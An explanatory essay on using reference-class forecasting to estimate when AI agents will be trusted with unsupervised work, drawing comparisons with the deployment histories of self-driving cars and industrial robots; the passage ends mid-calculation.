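# Choosing reference classes when forecasting the deployment of general-purpose AI agents

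## What is being forecast and what a reference class is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a company's own software. A chatbot answers a question, while an agent asked to repair a program opens the files, runs the tests, changes the code and runs the tests again. A person may approve every step or none. People who plan around these systems mainly need to know when users will routinely give an agent a day or more of work and use the result without watching it work.

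One way to answer is to look at how long people took to place that kind of trust in earlier technologies. In this method, known as reference-class forecasting, the forecaster picks a set of past cases similar enough to the present one, called the reference class, and uses their outcomes as the forecast. Choosing the class is difficult for AI agents because they resemble several earlier technologies with very different histories, and the choice can change the forecast by decades.

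### What counts as trust

Nobody can score a forecast about "trust" without a definition. A task is unsupervised if no person watches the steps and whoever receives the result uses it without a full check. At least three measurements approximate this. The first is the share of long tasks that users run without approval steps, which an agent's vendor can read from its logs. The second is paid use in which the customer checks at most a sample of the work before relying on it. The third is whether contracts and insurance policies make a supplier or an insurer bear the loss when an unsupervised agent makes a mistake.

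A forecast about how closely people supervise AI agents can be right under one definition of supervision and wrong under another. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned these approvals off entirely in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. A forecast that experienced users would soon stop approving steps in a large minority of sessions would have been right. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they were still watching. A programmer who approves no individual steps may also read every line at the end. Anthropic cannot see that later review, so its figures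 don't show how much work people used unchecked.

These tasks were mostly short. The median turn, from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand ran longer than roughly 45 minutes.

Approval steps can also disappear because a vendor redesigns the product. In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison discussed Claude Code's "auto mode", in which an automated check approves actions in place of the user. Willison agreed that this was safer than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, since they soon stop paying attention, but noted that in 11% of cases the mode would not have prevented the action. If a vendor made such a mode the default, the share of tasks without human approval could rise sharply within a week, even if the number of customers who skip the final check stayed the same.

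Contracts could allow unreviewed agent work before it becomes common or long afterwards. An insurer might cover an agent for one narrow job, such as matching invoices, while most people still supervise theirs closely. Equally, employees might send out unreviewed agent work for years before any contract allows it. Of the three measurements, paid use without full review is closest to the practical question, because skipping the review saves the human labour, but it is hard to observe from outside.

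### Three dates and two measures of ability

To compare agents with older technologies, forecasters can try to date the same three events for each: the first convincing public demonstration, the first paid use without supervision, and wide use, which by default means use by a tenth of potential users. The demo-to-deployment lag is the number of years between the first two events.

Keeping the dates separate prevents a common confusion about how long deployment took. Suppose engineers demonstrate a machine, a firm starts selling its unsupervised services in a single city twelve years later, and a tenth of potential customers use it thirty years after the demonstration. Deployment took twelve years by one measure and thirty by the other, so a careless forecaster who switches between them can make a technology look fast or slow.

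Choosing the dates still requires judgement. A staged demonstration may convince only investors, and a service that looks unsupervised may have staff monitoring it remotely. "Potential users" is especially hard to define for agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its business customers, with no other field above a few percentage points, so agents will reach a tenth of programmers long before they reach a tenth of office workers. Heavy use may also still be supervised. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic put average use at 20 hours a week per user, but a person can spend all of those hours checking the agent's work.

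Two measures of ability matter alongside the dates. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability such as 50% or 99%. The evaluation organisation METR, which tracks time horizons on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that they measure the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a task as long if it can be trivially split up, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. It publishes horizons at 50% and 80% success but none at 99%, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.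 METR can therefore measure horizons only up to about a day or two of work at 50% success, a rate at which few employers would leave a worker unchecked.

The other measure is the nine of reliability. An agent gains one nine when its failure rate falls tenfold, for example from ten failures per thousand jobs (99% success) to one (99.9%).

### Forecasting from similar cases

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out the reasoning behind reference classes in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), which distinguishes two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the plot and author of a new novel. Distributional information concerns the outcomes of similar cases, such as the sales of novels in general. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it. One result is what Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy, in which planners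 underestimate how long their projects will take despite having often missed their own deadlines.

Projects run late partly because many things can go wrong. A building goes up on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. With ten independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Planners who add slack seldom add enough, because they stay too close to their original estimate. Kahneman and Tversky advised asking instead how long similar projects usually take.

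Kahneman learned this first-hand in 1976, while working with a team in Israel on a school curriculum about judgement and decision making. He and Dan Lovallo told the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), which called the two ways of predicting the inside view and the outside view. After about a year, every member of the team wrote down how long the rest of the work would take, and the guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and the schools hardly used the curriculum.

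This story is weak evidence for the outside view. Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, conceded that the outside view's accuracy in this instance "was surely a fluke", but defended the method more generally because a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies. The 40% failure rate is the detail most relevant to technology. A forecaster who collects lags only from technologies that eventually arrived leaves out the ones that never did, and will be too confident that the new one will arrive at all.

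The 1977 report also gave a procedure for combining the class with what an expert knows about the case. The expert chooses a class, estimates its average outcome, makes an intuitive guess about the new case, and judges how well such guesses usually track reality. That last judgement is a correlation, *r*, between 0 and 1. The corrected forecast is

class average + *r* × (intuitive guess − class average).

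An editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books average 4,000. If the editor can correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, the correlation *r* between the editor's predictions and actual sales is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the forecast becomes 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. With no predictive skill, *r* is zero and the class average is the best guess for every book. Knowledge of the case narrows the range of likely outcomes less than one would expect. The range is multiplied by √(1 − *r*²), so a correlation of 0.4 leaves it 92% as wide as the range for the whole class. Kahneman and Tversky added that nobody had yet systematically evaluated the procedures.

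The method got its first official use in transport. Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reported average cost overruns of 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement in accuracy over 70 years. Flyvbjerg blamed optimism, and also deliberate understatement by promoters who wanted their projects approved, and offered a remedy for both in three steps:

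1. Identify a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a true comparison.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project within the distribution.

The British government adopted reference class forecasting for large transport projects in 2004. Flyvbjerg and co-authors wrote in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) that choosing the class "involves both art and science", and that finding comparable projects with valid data takes the most time. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) cautions that later adjusting the forecast for a project's special features can bring back the original bias, so any adjustment needs strong evidence.

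The founders of reference class forecasting were least sure of the method for new technologies. Flyvbjerg granted that the right class is harder to choose when a technology is unfamiliar. Kahneman and Tversky went further and listed the date of a cure for leukaemia among the "essentially unique" problems, for which little or no distributional information exists. They suggested a partial solution, which is to compare a different quantity. For example, development projects in different industries have incomparable costs, but one can compare the percentages by which they exceeded their budgets. The lag between demo and deployment can be used in the same way. A factory robot and a web-browsing agent are very different machines, but for both one can compare the number of years between an impressive demo and paid, unsupervised use.

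### The reference class problem

Even with a good unit, a forecaster still has to choose the reference class, and philosophers have known for a century and a half that statistics alone can't settle the choice. The logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance*. Suppose that nine in ten English people suffer from living in Madeira, and that nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so the two frequencies, though both correct, support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

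Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible advice, but it fails in Venn's case if nobody has counted English people with tuberculosis in Madeira. Narrowing the class also leaves less data, since a complete description of any case fits only that case. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem arises not only when probability is treated as a frequency but also under the other main interpretations, including degree of belief. He also argued that probabilities are fundamentally conditional: an outcome has a chance given membership of some class, and no further fact singles out one class as the right one. More recently, *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* explains that statistical tools can keep the problem small across a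 large batch of cases but cannot solve it for an individual one. They therefore cannot solve it for a forecast of when trusted AI agents will arrive, which is an individual case.

A coding agent fits several reference classes, which suggest different timescales for its deployment. It is software, which a vendor can copy for almost nothing and update overnight, and a new version of a program can reach most of its users within weeks. It is also an autonomous system that acts without a human operator, like a self-driving car, which suggests a wait of many years between demonstration and unsupervised service. If it spreads through most of the economy and pays off fully only after firms reorganise their work around it, it is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and its adoption is better measured in decades. It is also a stand-in for a worker. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task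 as one that a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could finish in two hours, and managers commonly stop checking a new hire's routine work within months.

Each description is accurate. A forecaster following Reichenbach's rule would choose the narrowest class, which is general-purpose agents that have already gone from demonstration to wide unsupervised use, but that class is empty.

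### Reference class or loose analogy?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, thinks that much of what people in this field call the "outside view" is mislabeled. *Taboo "Outside View"* lists methods that people had described to him that way, including extending a trend line, deferring to experts, averaging several methods by feel, and distrusting any claim that sounds like science fiction. He estimated that only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class. He objects that the label gives the other methods a scientific credibility that research supports only for reference classes, and he proposed that people drop the phrase and name the method they are using. He did not object to reference classes, or to analogies described as reference classes.

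The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a test for distinguishing the use of a reference class from an analogy. The forecaster is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another.

Some readers thought Kokotajlo had gone too far. One reviewer answered that people misuse "truth" and "entropy" too, and that remembering to take the outside view had often improved the reviewer's own predictions. The stronger reply is the record of forecasters who don't take the outside view. None of the several hundred transport forecasts that Flyvbjerg and colleagues reviewed had used a reference class, and their errors were large and mostly in one direction. Kokotajlo himself had also compiled supporting evidence from forecasting contests in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The project's volunteers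 predicted geopolitical events in a tournament from 2011 to 2015, and those with training noted which techniques they had used. Forecasts marked "comparison classes" had an average Brier score (a measure of error, so lower is better) of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the next-best technique.

That gap is impressive, but people may use comparison classes mainly on questions where good ones exist, and those questions are probably easier. The events were also at most a few years away. So the reply shows that reasoning from the details of a plan does badly where many similar cases are on record, but not that one comparison with self-driving cars beats careful reasoning about agents. Self-driving cars provide only one history, or perhaps two or three if one counts countries or companies separately, and Flyvbjerg's second step requires a distribution. General-purpose technologies may pass Yudkowsky's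 test, but only because steam engines and computers are so different from each other, and the class therefore gives a very wide range of dates.

Kokotajlo seems right on this point. A class of one gives little guidance on how long the wait will be, but it can show what caused the wait in that case, and a forecaster can then check whether agents face the same obstacle. For example, if self-driving cars were slow to deploy because a rare mistake on the road cannot be undone, it matters how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic put the figure at 0.8% of the actions it sampled. If such actions were spread at random, more than half of all 100-step tasks would include at least one.

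## The case for self-driving cars as the reference class

The self-driving car is the earlier technology most like an AI agent. Both act on their own in settings that nobody can fully describe in advance, and both get much of their skill from training on data. Factory robots that repeat one movement behind a fence and payroll programs that apply a formula to database fields work in much more predictable conditions. A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, has to handle roadworks, police officers and pedestrians who step out without looking, just as an agent repairing a program has to handle missing files and contradictory instructions.

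The history also suggests caution about impressive agents today. Engineers gave convincing demonstrations of self-driving cars early and investors put in tens of billions of dollars, but the first paid driverless service for the general public opened a decade or more after those demonstrations, in a few quiet suburbs. A good demonstration shows that a system can succeed but gives almost no information about how often it fails, and companies could not take the person out of the car until the failure rate was low enough. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving research, calls the slow work of lowering that rate the "march of nines". On this view, agents are now roughly where self-driving cars were around 2010.

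### Three dates for driverless cars

In November 2007 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, held the Urban Challenge, a race on a disused air base in California. Cars with nobody inside had to cover about 60 miles in under six hours while obeying traffic law and merging with other vehicles, some of them driven by people. Six of the eleven finalists finished. Google hired several of the engineers, started its own project in 2009, and revealed in October 2010 that its cars had driven 140,000 miles, mostly on public roads, with a person ready to take over. Either the race or Google's announcement can serve as the first convincing public demonstration.

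Paid, unsupervised use began in October 2020, when Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the general public in suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. A smaller group of invited riders had already taken such trips. The lag from demonstration to deployment was 13 years counting from the race, or 10 counting from Google's announcement.

Self-driving cars have not come into wide use, meaning use by a tenth of potential users, anywhere in the United States. Waymo reached a lower milestone, service in ten American metropolitan areas, on 24 February 2026, more than 18 years after the race. It did so by admitting its first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which it announced in *Ready to Ride*.

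A problem with measuring the wait for paid driverless rides from the 2007 race is that it includes years spent waiting for a technique that AI agents already have. The cars in that race ran mostly on hand-written rules. Deep learning, the method behind both modern robotaxis and AI agents, only took off in 2012, eight years before paid driverless rides began.

### What companies forecast

Most of the well-known forecasts came from companies with cars to sell or investors to keep.

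| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people would ride in self-driving cars within five years | Invited riders in Phoenix from 2017, with a safety driver; driverless rides for the public in 2020 |
| August 2013 | Nissan | Several self-driving models ready for sale by 2020 | Nissan sold only driver assistance |
| August 2016 | Ford | Cars without steering wheels, in high volume, for ride-hailing by 2021 | Argo AI, the self-driving company Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
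| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A car would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive by the deadline |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022, at night in part of San Francisco |
| March 2018 | Waymo | A fleet of up to 20,000 new Jaguars, to be built by about 2022, could serve a million trips a day | In February 2026 Waymo was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of the year |
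| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | A small service opened in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

Every forecast in the table was too early. Brin's and General Motors' were the closest, at about three years too early, and what General Motors promised arrived on a far smaller scale. But people tend to repeat the forecasts that failed badly, so a list like this one overstates how wrong the field was. A company's announcement is also poor evidence of what its engineers believed, and the errors fit Flyvbjerg's second explanation for bad transport forecasts, which is that promoters say what gets a project funded.

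### Christiano's bets

Early in 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher with no stake in the car business, bet at even odds that people would be able to use self-driving ride services in ten American cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he talked to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, 50 to 60% by the middle of 2017, and under 50% by 2018. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject, and relied mainly on the general argument that seven years is a long time and people are too confident that a technology's present limits will last.

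Christiano lost the bets, since only Waymo's service in Phoenix clearly met the standard when they came due. In 2023, he thought that with more experience he would have estimated a 30 to 40% chance from the 2016 evidence. He also thought that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the technology and the rules were by then mature enough that the exact date depended on chance events such as the pandemic.

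The loss is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it may seem. A forecaster who had put the chance of success at 60% gave failure a 40% chance, and one who had put it at 35% gave failure a 65% chance, so the outcome favours the second forecaster by only about 1.6 to 1. The dozen bets add almost no further evidence, since they all depended on the same event.

Christiano's private conversations with people in the industry are more informative. The three who worked on self-driving cars thought even a 50% chance was crazy. He concluded that the supposed wild optimism of the period consisted mostly of company valuations, vague headlines and Musk's statements. He found the reverse with general AI. In 2023 he gave about a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would be as economically important as cheap simulations of human experts, and the researchers he most respected thought that was too low. So a forecaster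 who distrusts today's agent builders because "they said the same about cars" is relying on a claim that the car engineers Christiano talked to did not make.

### How one crash ended Cruise's service

When Christiano conceded, a reader objected that Cruise also offered rides. The reader listed eight cities where Cruise was operating, had announced a service, or seemed to be preparing one. Within three months, Cruise had no driverless service in any of them.

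In August 2023 a California regulator allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver in the city hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October another state regulator, the Department of Motor Vehicles, suspended Cruise's driverless permits after finding that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

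Cruise's collapse shows that deployment can go backwards, which a simple lag doesn't capture. The software error contributed, but much of the damage came from the company's conduct after the crash, and Waymo kept running in the same city. The collapse also shows why a regulator may react more strongly to one error by a robotaxi than to one by a human driver, since the robotaxi's error is evidence about every car with the same software and not mainly about one driver. Customers of an AI agent have the same reason to worry, because a vendor runs identical copies of one model for all of them.

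### Christiano's second forecast, tested

In the discussion of the lost bets, Christiano also gave a new forecast of when a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest American cities. His median was 2.5 years, which points to about the end of January 2026. He had first written two years but raised it within a minute, and he told readers to judge the estimate's stability by that change.

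Whether he was right depends on which launches count. Waymo opened in its tenth metropolitan area less than a month after the median date, but one of the ten, Orlando, is not among the 50 largest cities. Excluding Orlando and counting only the central city of each area leaves nine. (Including San Jose and Mesa, two other large cities inside Waymo's service areas, brings the total above ten.) Nashville opened next and was accepting everyone by 29 June, according to *Waymo Cars Back On The Road And Accepting Passengers* (Byrom, 2026).

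Invitations complicate the count further. In the four cities that opened in February, Waymo gradually admitted riders from an interest list. It dropped the list in Dallas on 4 August (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026) and in Houston on 20 August, then opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to everyone on 14 October. In July the company had described its network as more than ten cities where anyone could download the app and ride, although three of the largest still had lists. The lists were substantial, since nearly 150,000 people had ridden in Dallas before it opened to everyone.

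On the strictest reading, which counts only central cities where riders need no invitation, Waymo passed ten cities by 14 October 2026 at the latest, eight and a half months after Christiano's median. On the loosest reading, it passed ten about a month after the median. Either result is good for a forecast made two and a half years ahead by someone who claimed to know nothing beyond the public announcements, though one accurate forecast doesn't establish much about a forecaster.

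The original bets also required ten cities. That took about ten years from 2016 instead of seven.

Christiano gave a longer median of 3.5 years, or early 2027, for a stricter standard that requires the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. Nashville is unlikely to meet that standard soon, because Waymo serves only about 60 of the city's roughly 500 square miles.

### Where robotaxis stand in late 2026

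Waymo added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and Las Vegas on 14 September (Chen, 2026, *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*), bringing its total to 15 cities. In California, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, a record and 50% more than a year earlier, according to calculations from state filings (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That is about 51,000 rides a day, or one ride a month for roughly every 25 Californians.

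Growth is less steady than that record suggests. Rides in the third quarter as a whole fell 3% from the second, while the distance driven rose 18%. Cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into new territory, but the filings don't contain enough information to tell. Forecasters can learn from this that a machine can be good enough to work unsupervised and still be used well below capacity.

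On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Nobody was hurt in the construction zone. The ban did not cover ordinary streets, which made it a much narrower response than the one Cruise met, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in every other market. This was the second time in 2026 that the company had stopped freeway rides in California over safety problems, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of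 Incidents*.

### Help from a distance

Driverless cars can still have human help. When a Waymo car encounters something it cannot interpret, it can contact a human agent, who supplies information about the scene. Waymo says this remote assistance has been part of the design from the beginning and is one reason it could expand safely.

In the third quarter of 2026, the remote team helped cars that had stopped in California 161,824 times, or about 4 times per 100 rides and once every 200 miles. The rate per mile did not change from the previous quarter, so the team's workload grows with the distance the fleet drives, including empty miles.

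These rides still count as unsupervised under the definition used for agents, because nobody watches a trip from start to finish. But they suggest a slightly different lesson from the usual one. Waymo could deploy its cars before they could handle everything, as long as they could recognise most of the situations they couldn't handle, stop safely and ask for help. Similarly, an agent that asked for help on four jobs in a hundred, and correctly judged that it could handle the rest, would save nearly all of the supervision time. The November incidents are more worrying because the cars carried on into a place where they shouldn't have been.

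### How safe the cars are

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers over 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to June 2026. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 82% fewer that caused any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. For the first category, that works out to about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

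Some of the limits make the cars look better than they are, and others work the other way:

- The comparison covers surface streets only, so it contains no evidence about the freeways from which California removed the cars.
- Deaths are too rare to judge separately. At the American average of about one per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused around three over the whole distance.
- People fail to report many crashes to the police. Waymo corrects the human figure for this in the any-injury comparison but not in the other two, which probably makes those two conservative.
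- An empty car has nobody in it to injure. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and deployments in its own cars were also down 95%.
- The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. An alert professional would be a harder standard, but Waymo found no public data on taxi drivers good enough to use.

Quartz, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, added that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance and that much of the research comes from Waymo or its partners. The second objection is weaker than it would be against an ordinary company claim, because peer-reviewed papers describe the method and anyone can download the crash data. None of these limits easily explains a gap this large in serious crashes. The technology now outperforms the average driver on city streets, but it is still spreading slowly.

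### One failure in ten billion decisions

In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance (2022) attributed the slow arrival of self-driving cars to a difference in how people measure success. Researchers usually score a model by its average performance on a test, while a driver has to be good in the worst case. A program that reads handwritten digits gets about 99.9% right, and a standard test can hardly measure anything better because it has only 10,000 images, some of them ambiguous.

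Human drivers operate on another scale. In the United States there is about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is

100,000,000 miles × 100 decisions per mile = 10,000,000,000 decisions per death,

or ten nines of reliability. The best comparable figure Vance could find for a deep learning system was 99.997%, from a research group that had trained a text generator specifically to avoid bad outputs. Its failure rate, 3 in 100,000, is about 300,000 times higher than the driver's. If each further nine takes about as much engineering as the last, closing a gap of more than five nines will take many years.

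The argument also applies to work that involves language. McDonald's serves 70 million people a day, and Vance guessed that about one news story a year reports an employee shouting racial slurs at a customer. If a tenth of such incidents reach the news, one occurs in roughly every 2.5 billion encounters. When Vance worked on an AI system for the company's drive-throughs, the team did not let the language model generate any text, and people approved every line of dialogue in advance.

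Readers replied that a driver does not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. Most decisions, if wrong, can be put right by the next one. A driver who drifts out of the lane notices and steers back, and one who sees something puzzling ahead slows down. This changes the arithmetic enormously. Suppose that one decision in 10,000 is wrong, that the driver then has two further chances to correct it, and that each chance fails independently one time in 1,000. The rate of fatal outcomes is

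1/10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000,000,

which is exactly Vance's figure, from a driver with only four nines per decision. The inputs are invented, and real errors are not independent, since a driver who has fallen asleep will miss every chance to correct. But the example shows that ten nines can be a property of the whole arrangement, in which the person is one part. Other readers credited the engineers who design roads and vehicles to forgive mistakes, and one pointed out that the jobs people do are those that people turned out to be reliable at.

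The reply is right about the decisions, but it doesn't change the standard for the finished product. Nobody will accept a robotaxi that kills more people per mile than human drivers do, however its builders count decisions. A forecast about agents should therefore consider how many chances there are to notice and undo an error before it does harm. There are many when an agent edits a private copy of a program, but there may be none when it sends a payment.

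### Christiano's objection

Christiano drew a similar conclusion from his lost bets. He thought people were reading too much into one example when they took self-driving cars to prove that reliability would delay every use of AI. Even among human jobs, driving is known for depending on vigilance, since most minutes are easy but drivers must avoid mistakes in the rare moments that are hard. Software engineers, by contrast, write tests, think about their code before anyone relies on it, and don't have to make a long series of snap judgements with no chance to check them. He called it "pretty ungrounded" to expect reliability to be as large an obstacle in software engineering.

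He also doubted that driving is easier than programming. Evolution made people excellent at seeing and reacting quickly, so driving feels simple, while engineering and science are recent and feel hard. If he is right, the common argument that "AI can't even drive yet" is weak evidence about when AI will be able to program.

Self-driving cars and AI agents also differ in hardware. A car's computer has to be small, cheap and low-power. One of Christiano's readers estimated that Tesla's chip reduced the car's range by about two-thirds of one percent, so a computer ten times as large would reduce it by about 6%, and one a hundred times as large would make the car impractical. AI agent developers can run a far larger model in a data centre if customers will pay for it.

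These objections to the comparison with self-driving cars are strongest for programming, the main business use of agents so far. They are weaker for an agent that answers customers or files tax returns, because no test suite exists for that work and the first sign of an error may be a complaint months later. Even in programming, tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Christiano still drew one general lesson from self-driving cars. He expected the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" to be larger throughout machine learning than outsiders guess, and admitted to having underestimated it more than once.

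### The lag applied to agents

Turning this history into a forecast requires a starting date for agents. A reasonable choice is March 2024, when the start-up Cognition showed Devin, which it called an AI software engineer, doing programming jobs by itself. Devin solved only about one in seven of a set of real software issues, but nearly half of the finalists in the 2007 race also failed to finish. Someone who finds the Devin demonstration unconvincing could start in 2025 and add a year to every date below.

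| Start of the clock for cars | Lag to paid driverless rides | Same lag for agents | Lag to ten metropolitan areas | Same lag for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA race, November 2007 | 13 years | 2037 | 18 years | 2042 |
| Google's announcement, October 2010 | 10 years | 2034 | 15 years | 2039 |
| Rise of deep learning, late 2012 | 8 years | 2032 | 13 years | 2037 |

The bottom row is probably the fairest, because agents, unlike the cars of 2007, were built from the start on the method their makers expect to deploy. Taken at face value, the class implies that the first paid, unsupervised use of agents on long tasks will come between about 2032 and 2034, with 2037 as the late case. The comparison is with suburban Phoenix, so this prediction is for a narrow service under favourable conditions. Use across many occupations would follow five or six years later. The spread in the table comes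 only from disagreement about when a single history began, so the true uncertainty is wider. If by 2029 customers routinely buy day-long programming work from agents and use it without fully checking it, Christiano's objection will have been right for programming, but bookkeeping or tax work could still take as long as the cars did.

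## The case for industrial robots as the reference class

Manufacturers put robots to work by changing the workplace to suit very limited machines, whereas self-driving car companies spent more than a decade building a machine that could cope with streets as they are. Since 1961, robots have done factory work without anyone watching each movement, and about five million are in use today. If agents follow the same path, they will first work unsupervised in narrow workflows redesigned around them, and people will continue to supervise them elsewhere for a long time.

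Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, explained why the workplace had to change to accommodate robots. They described the typical robot of their day as a stationary arm that repeated a stored path. It usually could not see or feel, so it failed whenever a part arrived out of place or the wrong way round. Engineers compensated with conveyors and with fixtures that held each part in exactly the same position. They also added switches to prevent accidents, guard rails to keep people away, and separate checks of the finished work. Spot welding suited robots best because a car factory made only a few types of body, positioned them precisely and never varied the job.

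### Three dates for factory robots

In 1961 General Motors (GM) put the first Unimate, a programmable arm, to work in a New Jersey plant, where it lifted hot castings out of a machine. An early Unimate ran for 100,000 hours in a GM factory, the equivalent of more than 11 years of nonstop operation, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991). The lag between the first convincing demonstration and the first paid, unsupervised use was close to zero.

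Growth was slow after that. Unimation, which made the arm, earned no profit until 1975, according to The New York Review of Books. But body welding, a favourable task, was automated quickly at one plant. By 1970 GM's plant at Lordstown, Ohio, had 26 Unimates, and machines did more than 90% of the welding, compared with 20 to 40% at ordinary plants, as Weber recounted in *GM Centennial* (2008).

Wide use is harder to date, because nobody counts the share of suitable jobs that robots do. One robot for every ten workers can serve as a rough proxy. Japan's car industry had passed that level by 1999, when it had one robot, broadly defined, for every six production workers (*World survey reports boom in robot investment*). South Korea is the only country whose whole manufacturing sector has passed it. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and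 Americas*, South Korea had 1,220 robots per 10,000 workers in 2024 after growth of 7% a year, so it must have reached 1,000 in about 2021. Wide use therefore took up to 38 years in a very favourable industry and about 60 years in the leading country.

Unimates worked alone for years, but on very short tasks. The Lordstown plant could build more than 100 cars an hour, so each Unimate's job, about 20 welds on a car, lasted roughly half a minute. METR would count a string of these jobs as many short tasks rather than one long one.

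### Forecasts for 1990

At the end of 1982, American factories had about 7,000 robots, and magazines were announcing a revolution. One forecast was that the United States would have 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. Hunt and Hunt pointed out that this was more than all the engineering and science technicians the country then employed. They reviewed what people closer to the industry expected and added their own forecast.

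| Forecaster | US robots expected in 1990 | Multiple of the 37,000 in use in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Robot Institute of America, the trade association | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | 94,000–95,000 | 2.6 |
| Laura Conigliaro, investment analyst | 122,000 | 3.3 |
| University of Michigan survey of experts | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Joseph Engelberger, president of Unimation | 150,000 | 4.1 |

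Every forecast was too high, even when compared with a count from September 1991. The United States had 53,000 robots by January 1995, according to WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995), so the lowest forecast came true about four years late. Assembly Magazine's *Robotics industry had a record 2005* put the total at 158,000, which means the highest forecast came true about 15 years late.

Hunt and Hunt already had the material for a better forecast. To put the excitement in perspective, they had looked up how fast two earlier technologies spread. The number of computers in the United States had grown by about 25% a year, and the number of numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal according to coded instructions, by about 15%. Applying those rates to 7,000 robots for eight years gives

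7,000 × 1.25⁸ ≈ 42,000 and 7,000 × 1.15⁸ ≈ 21,000.

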